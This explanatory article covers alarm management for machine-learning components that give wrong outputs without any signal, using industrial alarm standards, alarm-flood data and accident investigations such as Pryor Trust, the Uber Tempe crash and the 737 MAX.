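# Alarms for machine-learning components that fail without any signal

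## What an alarm is, and why a learned component can fail without one

Operators in refineries, chemical plants and power stations depend on alarms to learn that something has gone wrong. The usual alarm sounds when a value crosses a fixed limit. Some of those values now come from a learned component, a part of the system that is trained on data instead of following hand-written rules. A learned component can give a wrong value that looks normal and stays within the limit, so the alarm does not sound. Engineers can add a monitor, which is any mechanism that checks the learned component while it runs and can raise an alarm, but monitors also raise false alarms that the same operators have to deal with.

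In a hypothetical plant, a distillation column separates benzene from toluene. The laboratory measures the purity of the benzene only a few times a day, so between samples a model estimates it from the column's temperatures, pressures and flows. Engineers trained the model on plant records from years when the feed contained almost nothing but benzene and toluene. The purity alarm sounds if the estimate falls below 99.0%, and the estimate is 99.5%. The plant changes supplier, and the new feed contains a little cyclohexane, which boils within a degree of benzene and leaves the top of the column with it. True purity falls to 98.0%, but the alarm doesn't sound because the estimate is still 99.5%.

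At a fixed pressure, the temperature of a boiling mixture of benzene and toluene determines its composition, so a model can learn to estimate composition from temperature. Once a third liquid is present, many compositions share one temperature, and the model can no longer do this. Its estimate of the benzene's purity may even slowly rise, because a little cyclohexane lowers the boiling point of benzene, and in the training records a lower temperature near the top of the column went with a purer product. Every reading stays within its normal range, and substandard benzene flows into the tank until the next laboratory result.

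This is a silent inference error: a wrong output from a learned component with no crash, error code or out-of-range reading to reveal it. Had the model's program crashed, the estimate would have frozen or vanished, and the control system could have flagged the lost signal. A broken temperature probe usually sends a signal off the end of its scale. An out-of-range reading crosses a limit, which is the very thing a conventional alarm detects. (A probe that drifts slowly can also mislead without any signal, but then the instrument is at fault. In the column every instrument reads correctly and the error arises in the step from readings to purity.)

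*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why learned components are prone to failing without a signal in perception, the interpretation of camera images and other sensor signals. A network learns from examples, so nobody has written a specification of the conditions in which it works. Its internal workings are hard to trace, and it has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Its confidence score is also a poor guide, because the score can be high when the output is wrong. Older safety monitors often assumed that the system had perceived its surroundings correctly and checked only the decisions that followed. The purity alarm at the column has the same weakness, because it compares the estimate with a limit and assumes that the estimate is correct.

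Errors occur even on familiar data. The best image classifier in the survey was right on close to 91% of test images from the same source as its training images. Unfamiliar data cause more errors. A network trained on street scenes without a category for dogs cannot label a dog correctly, and a pedestrian detector trained in summer may miss people in winter coats. The column fits neither case well, because its inputs hardly change but the rule that links them to right answers does. Ferreira and colleagues define a distributional shift as the reverse, a change in the inputs while the rule stays the same. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs would therefore detect little at the column. The survey also recommends judging a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, because some unfamiliar inputs do no harm and some familiar ones produce errors.

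### The operator must have something to do

The main standard for alarms in these industries is the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which engineers call ISA-18.2. Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* (2019) gives the standard's definition of an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an equipment malfunction, a process deviation or an "abnormal condition requiring a timely response".

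The last three words matter most. Nicholas Sands, a DuPont engineer and co-chair of the committee behind the standard, explained them in the same article: the operator must have a defined response that corrects the condition, and the response must take "minutes, not days". The British safety regulator, HSE, similarly says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that the operator needs enough time to carry out the defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. Dunn and Sands write in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that there would be no alarms if there were no operator.

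A signal that the purity model may be wrong becomes an alarm only once someone has decided what the operator should do, such as switch the purity controller to manual, divert the product to a holding tank and send a sample to the laboratory. The operator also needs enough time to do it. The international counterpart of ISA-18.2, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Diagnosis is likely to be the slow step after a silent inference error, because everything else on the screen looks normal. The operator of a column may have an hour for all three steps. When a car's network misses a pedestrian, there is only about a second to respond, so an automatic reaction makes more sense than an alarm.

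Dunn and Sands base an alarm's priority on urgency and on what they call the operator-preventable consequence, the difference between what happens if the operator responds and what happens if not. They criticize the practice, hard-coded in some control systems, of giving an alarm higher priority the further a value is from its normal range. A silent inference error would get no priority under that practice, since the value never leaves the range, but it could rank high under their own rule.

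Much of what a monitor detects warrants a lesser notification than an alarm. exida's *When is an “alarm” not an alarm?* lists the four kinds of notification in the current vocabulary. One of them, "notice", is the newer name for what engineers used to call a message. The examples in the table use the column again.

| Notification | Condition and response | Example at the column |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Abnormal; the operator must respond in time | Purity estimate unreliable: switch to manual and divert product |
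| Alert | Abnormal; someone should assess or act, but the case falls short of an alarm | Purity model has drifted slightly over the past month |
| Prompt | Normal operation; needs a timely response | Enter the laboratory result |
| Notice (formerly message) | Needs no timely response | New version of the purity model in service |

An alert need not go to the operator. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) cover alerts, prompts and notices for other roles too, so an alert about the slow drift in the table could go to a process engineer who has days to look into it. In an earlier technical report on advanced alarm methods, ISA observed that notifications from model-based prediction are often alerts, partly because they are not immediately urgent. The same may well be true of many warnings about learned components.

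ISA-18.2 treats the care of alarms as a lifecycle of ten stages:

1. Philosophy: the site's written rules and goals for alarms.
2. Identification: a search for conditions that may need an alarm.
3. Rationalization: the review that decides whether each candidate is justified and records its cause, consequence, response and priority.
4. Detailed design: limits, delays and displays.
5. Implementation: installation, testing and training.
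6. Operation: the alarm in service.
7. Maintenance: repair and periodic tests.
8. Monitoring and assessment: measurement of performance against the goals.
9. Management of change: approval of every modification.
10. Audit: a periodic check that people follow the procedures.

Sands told his audience that rationalization at DuPont eliminated about half the alarms and changed 80% of the priorities. Rationalization is harder to apply to learned components, if only because the probable cause of a wrong estimate is often unknown when the alarm sounds.

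### How many alarms one operator can handle

Rationalization removes a surplus of alarms that built up once alarms became cheap to add. According to Sands, each new alarm on the old panel boards cost about $5,000. Computerized control systems made extra alarms free, and plants justified the new systems by cutting the number of operators by about 75%, so fewer people faced many more alarms. A monitor on a learned component is also software, and engineers can add one almost as cheaply.

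Dunn and Sands measure alarm load as the average number of alarms per hour at one operator's console, typically over a month. Fewer than six an hour is very likely to be acceptable, 12 is about the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 is very likely too demanding. Some plants have reported averages above 1,000. The benchmarks reflect what a person can sustain over a shift, but Dunn and Sands cite no experiment for the exact values and concede that not everyone agrees on them. The manageable rate also depends on the type of process and the complexity of the response. An alarm that asks an operator to work out whether a model is wrong probably takes longer to handle than one for a high tank level, so an operator who receives many such alarms may reach the limit at a lower hourly rate.

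Other guidance gives nearly the same figures. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) lists an average of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, as acceptable under the IEC standard, and fewer than that under EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. All these figures cover every alarm at the console, so alarms from monitors on learned components count toward the same limit as those from pumps, tanks and compressors.

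An average alarm rate can hide an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle. In IChemE's example, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the EEMUA guide allows fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, a target that many hazardous sites would find hard to meet. A learned component's inputs are most likely to depart from its training data during a plant upset, so its monitors may add alarms to a flood that has already begun.

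Part of the allowance goes to nuisance alarms, which sound needlessly, repeat excessively or fail to clear after the response. The classic form is chattering, where an alarm repeatedly sounds and clears. Any monitor that compares a fluctuating quantity with a threshold can produce it. Dunn and Sands recommend a deadband, a margin by which the value must move back past the threshold before the alarm clears, or an off-delay, which holds the alarm on for a set time. A deadband of 1% or an off-delay of five seconds greatly reduces chattering, and an off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster into a single alarm. Neither remedy helps with a stale alarm, one that stays on for more than 24 hours. A monitor that correctly detects the cyclohexane could produce a stale alarm, because the model will remain wrong until engineers retrain it or the old feed returns.

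### Editions and related documents

The current edition of ISA-18.2 dates from 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted the first edition, published in 2009, as IEC 62682 in 2014. The ISA committee then used the IEC text as the starting point for its 2016 edition (Bassett, 2021, *ISA18 Update*). IEC's second edition, published in December 2022, incorporated minor technical changes from ISA's 2016 text. The two standards therefore differ little in substance.

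EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 as a guide to good practice, is older than both. The IEC committee tried to keep its own terms consistent with the guide's. EEMUA's *Alarm systems* (2024) is the fourth edition and replaced the 2013 edition.

Another revision of ISA-18.2 is under way. ISA announced in late 2022 that work would begin in 2023. No draft appears in ISA's *ANSI Public Review*, a list of standards open for comment that runs to December 2025, and ISA's 2026 publication news mentions no new edition.

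### Three sources of alarms for silent errors

A shadow model is a second model that receives the same inputs as the live one, but the plant uses its output only for comparison. At the column, it might be another purity model built by a different method. If engineers trained both models on records without cyclohexane, both may wrongly show 99.5%. This would be a common-mode error, in which the monitored component and its monitor fail together and no alarm sounds.

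A disagreement monitor raises an alarm when the outputs of two or more models or sensors differ by more than a set amount. It can compare a live model with its shadow model or with an instrument that works on a different principle. If the threshold is half a percentage point, the monitor would raise an alarm when the model gives 99.5% and an online analyser reads 98.0%.

An invariant check tests whether an output obeys a rule known to hold, such as that mass is conserved or that a tracked object cannot vanish from one camera frame and return in the next. When the column runs steadily, the amount of benzene leaving it must equal the amount entering. The false estimate overstates the outflow by about 1.5%. The check could catch this error if the plant measures the benzene in the feed, but ordinary flow meter errors might hide a gap that small.

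Two measures describe how much trouble any of these monitors causes. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs, or of successful runs, on which the monitor raises an alarm. The unit matters because a single run may contain thousands of outputs, so a rate of 1% per output can mean dozens of false alarms in one run. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that point to a real error, which is closer to what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to believe an alarm. A monitor can have a low false-alarm rate and still have a low positive predictive value, because when real errors are rare, even a tiny share of the correct outputs can outnumber them.

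## What control-room records show about alarm floods

Monitors on machine-learning components will add alarms to control rooms that often have too many already. Control systems log when each alarm sounds and clears, and investigators have used these logs to reconstruct what operators faced before an accident.

On 24 July 1994 an explosion wrecked part of Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE found that the outlet valve of a process vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbon kept flowing into the vessel, overfilled it and burst out of the flare system. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) reports that two operators received 275 "different" alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds on average. HSE gives the number without the word "different", so it may include repeats.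 According to Human Factors 101, HSE later advised making safety-critical alarms distinguishable from the rest and limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor. HSE also said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rest on an operator's response to an alarm.

On 22 January 2018, the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma blew out and killed five workers. Gas had entered the well while the crew was pulling out the drill pipe, but the alarms were silent, apparently because the drillers had switched them off. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), the rig's data show that the driller turned off the entire alarm system at 6:30 the evening before. It stayed off for the 14 hours until the blowout, except for 20 seconds after the morning shift change, when the new driller probably turned it on and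 off again. Nobody knows why the drillers did this. The supplier of the rig's data system compiled the record from its developers' logs and warned that it had not validated the process.

CSB used the recorded sensor values to work out which alarms would have sounded if the alarm system had been on. Most would have been irrelevant. For several hours a closed valve kept fluid from the well out of the main storage pits, so the volume in the pits changed only when the crew moved fluid around. The pit alarms would have sounded anyway. Around midnight, while the crew circulated fluid through the well, a few real warnings would have sounded among irrelevant ones. Between 1:10 and 7:50 a.m., no alarm would have indicated the gas. The well blew out at 8:36. CSB concluded that the alarm system would not have alerted the driller to the blowout even if it had been on.

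The drilling contractor, Patterson-UTI, had no alarm philosophy and had not rationalized its alarms. It also lacked state-based alarming, in which the active alarms change with the operation under way. CSB thought a simple version would have been enough, one that turned off the pit alarms when the pits were not in use and let the driller disable the flow alarm when certain pumps were running. CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 39* records that the industry's guidelines now cover state-based alarms.

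Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours before a fire killed two workers there in September 2022. They received 281 alarms in the worst ten minutes, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* blames the excess alarms for delays and errors in the response to the overflow of naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, that preceded the fire. CSB reports that the refinery now measures alarm floods daily and monthly and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

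### Alarm rates in ordinary operation

Logs from plants that had no accident also show high alarm rates. Wang and colleagues collected figures from several surveys and added a month of data from a 300-megawatt power unit in Shandong, China. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives lower figures from a study by the Abnormal Situation Management consortium, an industry research group. The table lists all rates in alarms per ten minutes so they can be compared with the benchmark of about one.

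| Where | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 15 British plants, survey for HSE | 2 to 33 | 72 to 625 |
| BP Oil plants | 17 to 60 | 150 to 560 |
| Shandong power unit, March 2014 | 119 | 342 |
| 29 Japanese chemical plants, per operator | up to 7.5 | |
| 37 consoles, consortium study | 2.3 | |
| Offshore drilling rigs, paper quoted by CSB | 6 to 50 | |
| Toledo refinery, 12 hours before the fire | about 52 | 281 |

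The rows are not strictly comparable. The Japanese figures are per operator and the consortium's are per console, but most of the others cover a whole plant or unit, where several people may have shared the alarms. This could explain much of the gap between 2.3 and 119. Even so, 15 of the 29 Japanese plants exceeded the benchmark after the researchers adjusted for the number of operators.

At the Shandong plant, even the quietest ten minutes of the month contained 19 alarms. If one person handled all the plant's alarms, that person was in a flood, by the usual threshold, continuously for 31 days. Wang and colleagues mention no accident in that month. Floods defined this way are too common in such a plant to help much in predicting when an accident will happen.

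The evidence that high peak alarm rates lead to incidents is limited. In *The Connection of peak alarm rates to plant incidents*, Beebe, Ferrer and Logerot (2012) argue that ordinary rationalization, which sets each alarm's limits once for all conditions, can reduce the average alarm rate but does not help operators during floods. The argument is plausible, and Pryor Trust is consistent with it. But accident reports cover only the floods that ended badly, and a serious upset can cause both the flood and the accident. Measuring how much the flood itself adds to the risk would require comparing similar upsets with many alarms and with few. CSB's finding about Toledo is stronger evidence than a correlation because investigators traced the delays to the flood, but a single case cannot establish how often floods cause such delays.

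*Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* compared the companies' alarm reports with the EEMUA and ISA benchmarks and found that the standards did not match operators' actual workloads. It called for a further review of the rates and of what counts as an alarm.

A small number of alarms, which engineers call bad actors, often produce much of the alarm load. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 alarm systems in which chattering alarms accounted for over 70% of all occurrences on average. Another source they cite gives a share of 10% to 60%. Both figures come from books on alarm management, and the wide range suggests that a plant should count its own chattering alarms. If the higher figure applies, repairing a few alarms would help operators more than reviewing thousands.

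Researchers have also asked operators which alarms are useful. The standard questionnaire comes from the British survey in the table and has five categories: action, check, noted, little use and nuisance. The EEMUA guide turned the answers into a target score, although the survey had described its weightings as "fairly arbitrary". *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) tested whether operators agree with each other. Qualified operators from one British plant sat at a realistic simulator and rated the same alarms in the same order, 13 in one scenario and six in another. Their agreement scores were 0.175 and 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for serious decisions.

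All 13 operators agreed that one alarm needed action. For another, five said it needed action, three said to check it, four said to note it and one called it a nuisance. The sample was small and from a single site, but this disagreement makes survey figures for the share of nuisance alarms hard to trust. An engineer who asks operators whether a new monitor's alarms are useful could get answers that vary as much, unless the required response is clear beforehand.

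### Chattering and duplicate alarms

One alarm on the Shandong unit compares 54 temperature sensors and sounds when the hottest reading exceeds the coolest by 8°C. Random noise in the signals kept pushing this difference over the limit and back. The alarm sounded 105 times in one hour, never for longer than two one-second samples, which was too short for an operator to do anything useful.

One remedy is a deadband. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that run a simulated chemical plant, gives the rule for a high alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h*:

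- the alarm sounds when the value reaches or exceeds *L*;
- it clears only when the value falls below *L* − *h*.

If the disagreement monitor at the distillation column had a limit of 0.5 percentage points and a deadband of 0.1, its alarm would sound when the model and the analyser differed by 0.5 points and stay on until the difference dropped below 0.4. Small fluctuations around 0.5 would produce one alarm instead of dozens.

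An on-delay holds an alarm back until the value has stayed past the limit for a set period. If the Shandong alarm had required three samples in a row, none of the 105 alarms would have sounded, and a real one would have come two seconds later. An off-delay lets the first alarm through at once, so it suits conditions that need a quick response from the operator. Neither delay helps much against a slow, regular oscillation. In the British survey, a control system that kept switching on and off produced oscillations with a period of 43 minutes, and a delay of a few seconds would not have reduced the resulting alarms. The better remedy is to repair the control loop.

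Until someone does, the operator can shelve the alarm, which means hiding it temporarily while the rest stay active. The control system for a liquid-argon particle detector at Fermilab, the US physics laboratory, offers shelving, deadbands and delays, and sends remote notifications of non-critical alarms only in business hours (*Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab*, 2025). With shelving, the drillers at Pryor Trust could have hidden the irrelevant alarms instead of turning everything off, though they would have had many to hide. Shelving carries a risk for monitors on learned components, because if the operator shelves the purity alarm while engineers retrain the model, the plant has no warning of a second, unrelated error in the same estimate.

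Some alarms are duplicates by design. Three sensors on the Shandong unit measure main steam temperature, and each has its own high and low alarm, so a single hot spell can set off three alarms. Wang and colleagues recommend combining the readings and using one high and one low alarm. Likewise, a model checked against three shadow models needs one alarm for disagreement, and whoever investigates can view the individual comparisons on a screen.

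### Alarms that ignore the state of the plant

A fixed alarm limit can be right in one operating state and wrong in another. When the water level in the Shandong unit's boiler dropped suddenly, the control system increased the flow from a feed pump. The flow passed its high limit of 560 tonnes an hour and set off an alarm, although the pump was working as intended. Later the pump shut down, also as intended, and the low-flow alarm sounded.

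State-based suppression disables the second alarm whenever the pump is off. The first alarm needs a moving limit. The flow stayed in proportion to a related electric current throughout the episode, so Wang and colleagues suggest an alarm that sounds when the proportion changes. This is close to an invariant check, because it tests the relationship between two readings instead of the size of one.

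More than 100 control loops on the unit also set off an alarm whenever they switch from automatic to manual. Operators often make the switch themselves, so the alarm gives them no new information. At the distillation column, switching to manual is part of the right response to an unreliable purity estimate. On a system configured like the one in Shandong, the operator would get another alarm for responding correctly. Wang and colleagues would keep the alarm only when the control system forces the change.

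Suppressing alarms safely requires knowing the state of the operation. At Pryor Trust, it would have been safe to ignore the pit alarms only while no fluid from the well was reaching the pits, and a driller who selected the wrong mode could have hidden a real warning. If a learned component identifies the state instead, it could make the same mistake without any sign of an error.

### One fault, many alarms

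The causes described so far produce mostly unnecessary alarms, but a flood can also consist largely of correct ones. CSB recounts that at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and operators had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

Wang and colleagues trace a smaller case through the Shandong log. At 23:36:07 on 24 January 2014, an alarm sounded for high steam pressure. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, and the pressure kept rising. When they noticed, they shut down two coal mills. The pressure then fell so sharply that the water level in the boiler drum shot up, which triggered an emergency shutdown of the whole unit at 23:49:13. Eighty alarms had sounded in 13 minutes because pipes and control loops had carried the disturbance between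 pieces of equipment, each with its own alarms.

Deadbands and delays can't remove alarms like these, because the values really are abnormal. The remedy is to group the alarms by cause, so that the operator sees the original fault first and its consequences beneath it. Finding the cause is the hard part, because the first alarm in the log may not come from the original fault. A fast-moving variable with a tight limit can trigger its alarm before the slower variable that started the sequence.

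Engineers can write the grouping rules by hand. *The Array Control and Data Acquisition software of the Cherenkov Telescope Array* (2026) describes an astronomical observatory's alarm system that combines several readings and alarms into one, using rules in a database. Other methods infer the links between alarms from past logs. *LMT* (2026) applies a statistical method for finding causes to a factory machine's alarm log. The log had only 97 alarms for one week, because the machine often stops after an alarm until someone fixes the problem. Rare faults will leave even fewer examples to learn from.

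The largest reduction among the recent results comes from business computing. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) tested LOGOS, a system that links related faults into groups and presents each group as one alert. Administrators had received a median of 1,658 alerts per incident, and LOGOS produced a median of 12. A language model could reach at least a partial diagnosis from the groups in 20 of 25 incidents, and the median lead time in those 20 was 16 hours. The test used recorded incidents, so it could not measure whether administrators would have acted sooner. An administrator with 16 hours also has far more time to study a group of alerts than an operator with ten minutes.

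### When many functions share one model

A learned component can spread a fault to other parts of a plant, much as a pipe can. Suppose the purity estimate at the column goes to the purity controller, an energy-saving program, a product-blending calculation and seven other functions, each with its own monitor. One wrong estimate could trip all ten monitors at once, which is enough to count as a flood. If the controller also acts on the error, temperatures and flows may shift enough to trigger conventional alarms too. None of these alarms would necessarily show that the model was the source.

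Grouping should be easier here than in the Shandong boiler, because the engineers know which functions use the estimate. They can put all ten monitors under one alarm for the model and show the details on request. If only one monitor trips, the fault is more likely in that function or its monitor than in the model. The group should not simply hide the individual alarms, because a second fault may begin while the first is still active.

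State-based suppression can also be applied to model monitors. A purity model trained on steady operation, for example, will probably be unreliable during start-up, and its monitors may sound continuously. Turning them off is reasonable only if the plant also stops using the model's estimate, because otherwise engineers remove the warning when the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Errors that leave no entry in the log

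An alarm log doesn't record alarms that should have sounded but didn't. At Pryor Trust, gas pushed 31 barrels of fluid into a small measuring tank in the last hours before the blowout. The tank's alarms were set to sound only when it was almost full or almost empty, so this gain would not have set off an alarm even if the system had been on. The CSB found the gain because the tank's level readings had survived separately.

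The column's records would be less helpful, because engineers could not detect the wrong purity estimate from the alarm log or the sensor data alone, though they could from the laboratory result. To count missed alarms of this kind, they have to compare the model's past estimates with an independent measurement and look for large errors when no alarm sounded.

Most standards and guidelines concentrate on the alarm load on operators (Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues, 2021, *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*). By that measure, a model that is wrong all month without an alarm looks excellent, and deleting a useful alarm improves the score as much as deleting a useless one. Logs are also a poor guide to how operators responded to alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control-room behaviour, notes that the way a gas company recorded its data made it difficult to extract meaningful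 measures of operator behaviour. A log may show when someone acknowledged an alarm, but not whether they understood it or only wanted to stop the noise.

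## What incident reports show about failures that raised no alarm

By comparing a system's recorded data with what happened around it, accident investigators can sometimes work out which alarms should have sounded. They normally do this only after serious harm, so their reports cover a small and unrepresentative share of the inference errors that raise no alarm.

### Changing labels in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman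 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
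| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so each change removed the evidence that the woman was walking across the road. A steady "pedestrian" label might have let the system predict her path from her speed and direction, although Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

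The wrong labels probably came from a learned component. The rule about earlier positions was a design decision that made each labelling error worse.

The object's label changed at least five times, not counting the switches between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. A real object does not turn from a car into a bicycle, so an invariant check could have raised an alarm. The second change came 4.2 seconds before impact. By NTSB's figures, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard about two seconds before impact, so an alarm at the second change would have left the operator roughly two seconds to look up, recognize the danger and start braking.

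That calculation relies on hindsight. Labels may also change often for harmless objects, in which case a check strict enough to raise an alarm in Tempe might have raised many on every trip. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, a fix that does not depend on an alarm.

### Braking delayed because of false alarms

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control during that time. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary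 manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the one-second delay began.

This was an on-delay, like the one that would have stopped the chattering alarm at the Shandong power unit. A two-second delay is usually acceptable at a power unit, but in Tempe a one-second delay used up most of the time left before impact. When the delay ended, the system could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown.

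Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash, and the wrong predictions over the previous four seconds mattered more. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within Uber's limits from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. Because Uber limited how quickly deceleration could change, the brakes needed more than a second to reach full permitted force.

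The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with the decision not to brake when a crash was unavoidable. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on changes in deceleration to 20 metres per second cubed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

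The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which could have detected the woman, but Uber's design turned both off whenever its own system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. If they had done so earlier, Volvo's system could have run as a shadow model or taken over the braking.

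Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. A warning alone would have left an operator about half a second to start braking, so most of the benefit came from the automatic response. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian detection worked only up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed for most of the approach. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing group, repeated the scene on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. Both tests support NTSB's view that Uber had removed a useful safeguard, but their designers already knew what the car would encounter.

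The last safeguard was the operator, who looked down towards her phone for about five of the final six seconds while it streamed a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and criticized Uber's supervision of its operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. She received no comparable alert when the system could not identify an object ahead.

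### Monitors that missed the danger

In Tempe, nothing monitored whether the labels made sense. Tesla did monitor one weakness of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its camera-only driver-assistance system. When the company began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect poor camera performance. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined this software in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

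NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or particles in the air, or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's records included more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

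The monitor may have failed under the same conditions as the component it was meant to watch. If it estimates visibility from the camera images, glare can cause errors in both at once, known as a common-mode error. Radar works on a different principle, so a monitor that flagged disagreements between radar and the cameras might have caught some of these errors. NHTSA has not tested that idea, and radar would add false alarms of its own.

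Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA in June 2024. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents, but it already knew the details of those crashes when it made the estimate. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and it has not yet made a final finding about its concerns. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

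Two crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, show that a driver-monitoring system can also miss danger. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record that either the drivers or the cars braked or steered before impact. The cars' collision-avoidance systems were probably not capable of avoiding a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed.

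Ford had fitted a camera to detect when a driver stopped watching the road. Its software started a timer when the driver looked away, but a brief glance back reset it. The San Antonio driver looked away repeatedly, with only short glances at the road in between. Resetting the timer sensibly avoids nuisance alarms when drivers check a mirror, but it fails when the glances away add up. The NTSB therefore called for systems that assess glances over a longer period. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

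### Degraded answers from a language model

A language model can also give worse answers while still responding normally. In 2025 Anthropic opened an incident about degraded quality in some answers from its Claude models. The incident's public status log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still investigating the following week. On 12 September it found that one of the faults also affected Claude Opus 3. Ten minutes later it announced that it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations. It closed the incident on 17 September and published a technical postmortem of three issues.

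Anthropic's reference to "reported quality issues" suggests that people's complaints helped reveal the faults. A poor answer arrives as ordinary text, so a count of failed requests would not detect it. Engineers could regularly send the same questions to the live model and to a shadow model, a reference copy they know to be sound, and compare the answers. Setting the alarm threshold would be harder than at the distillation column, where one purity estimate can be subtracted from the other, because two good answers can use quite different words.

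### The alert that did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes provide a comparison from hand-written software. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both aircraft, the left sensor gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

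The aircraft had a sensor on each side, and Boeing had specified an alert for when the two differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This was a disagreement monitor with an on-delay, in the terms used for learned components. The Lion Air sensors differed by about 20 degrees throughout the flight, and the Ethiopian sensors by as much as 59 degrees. But the alert worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash.

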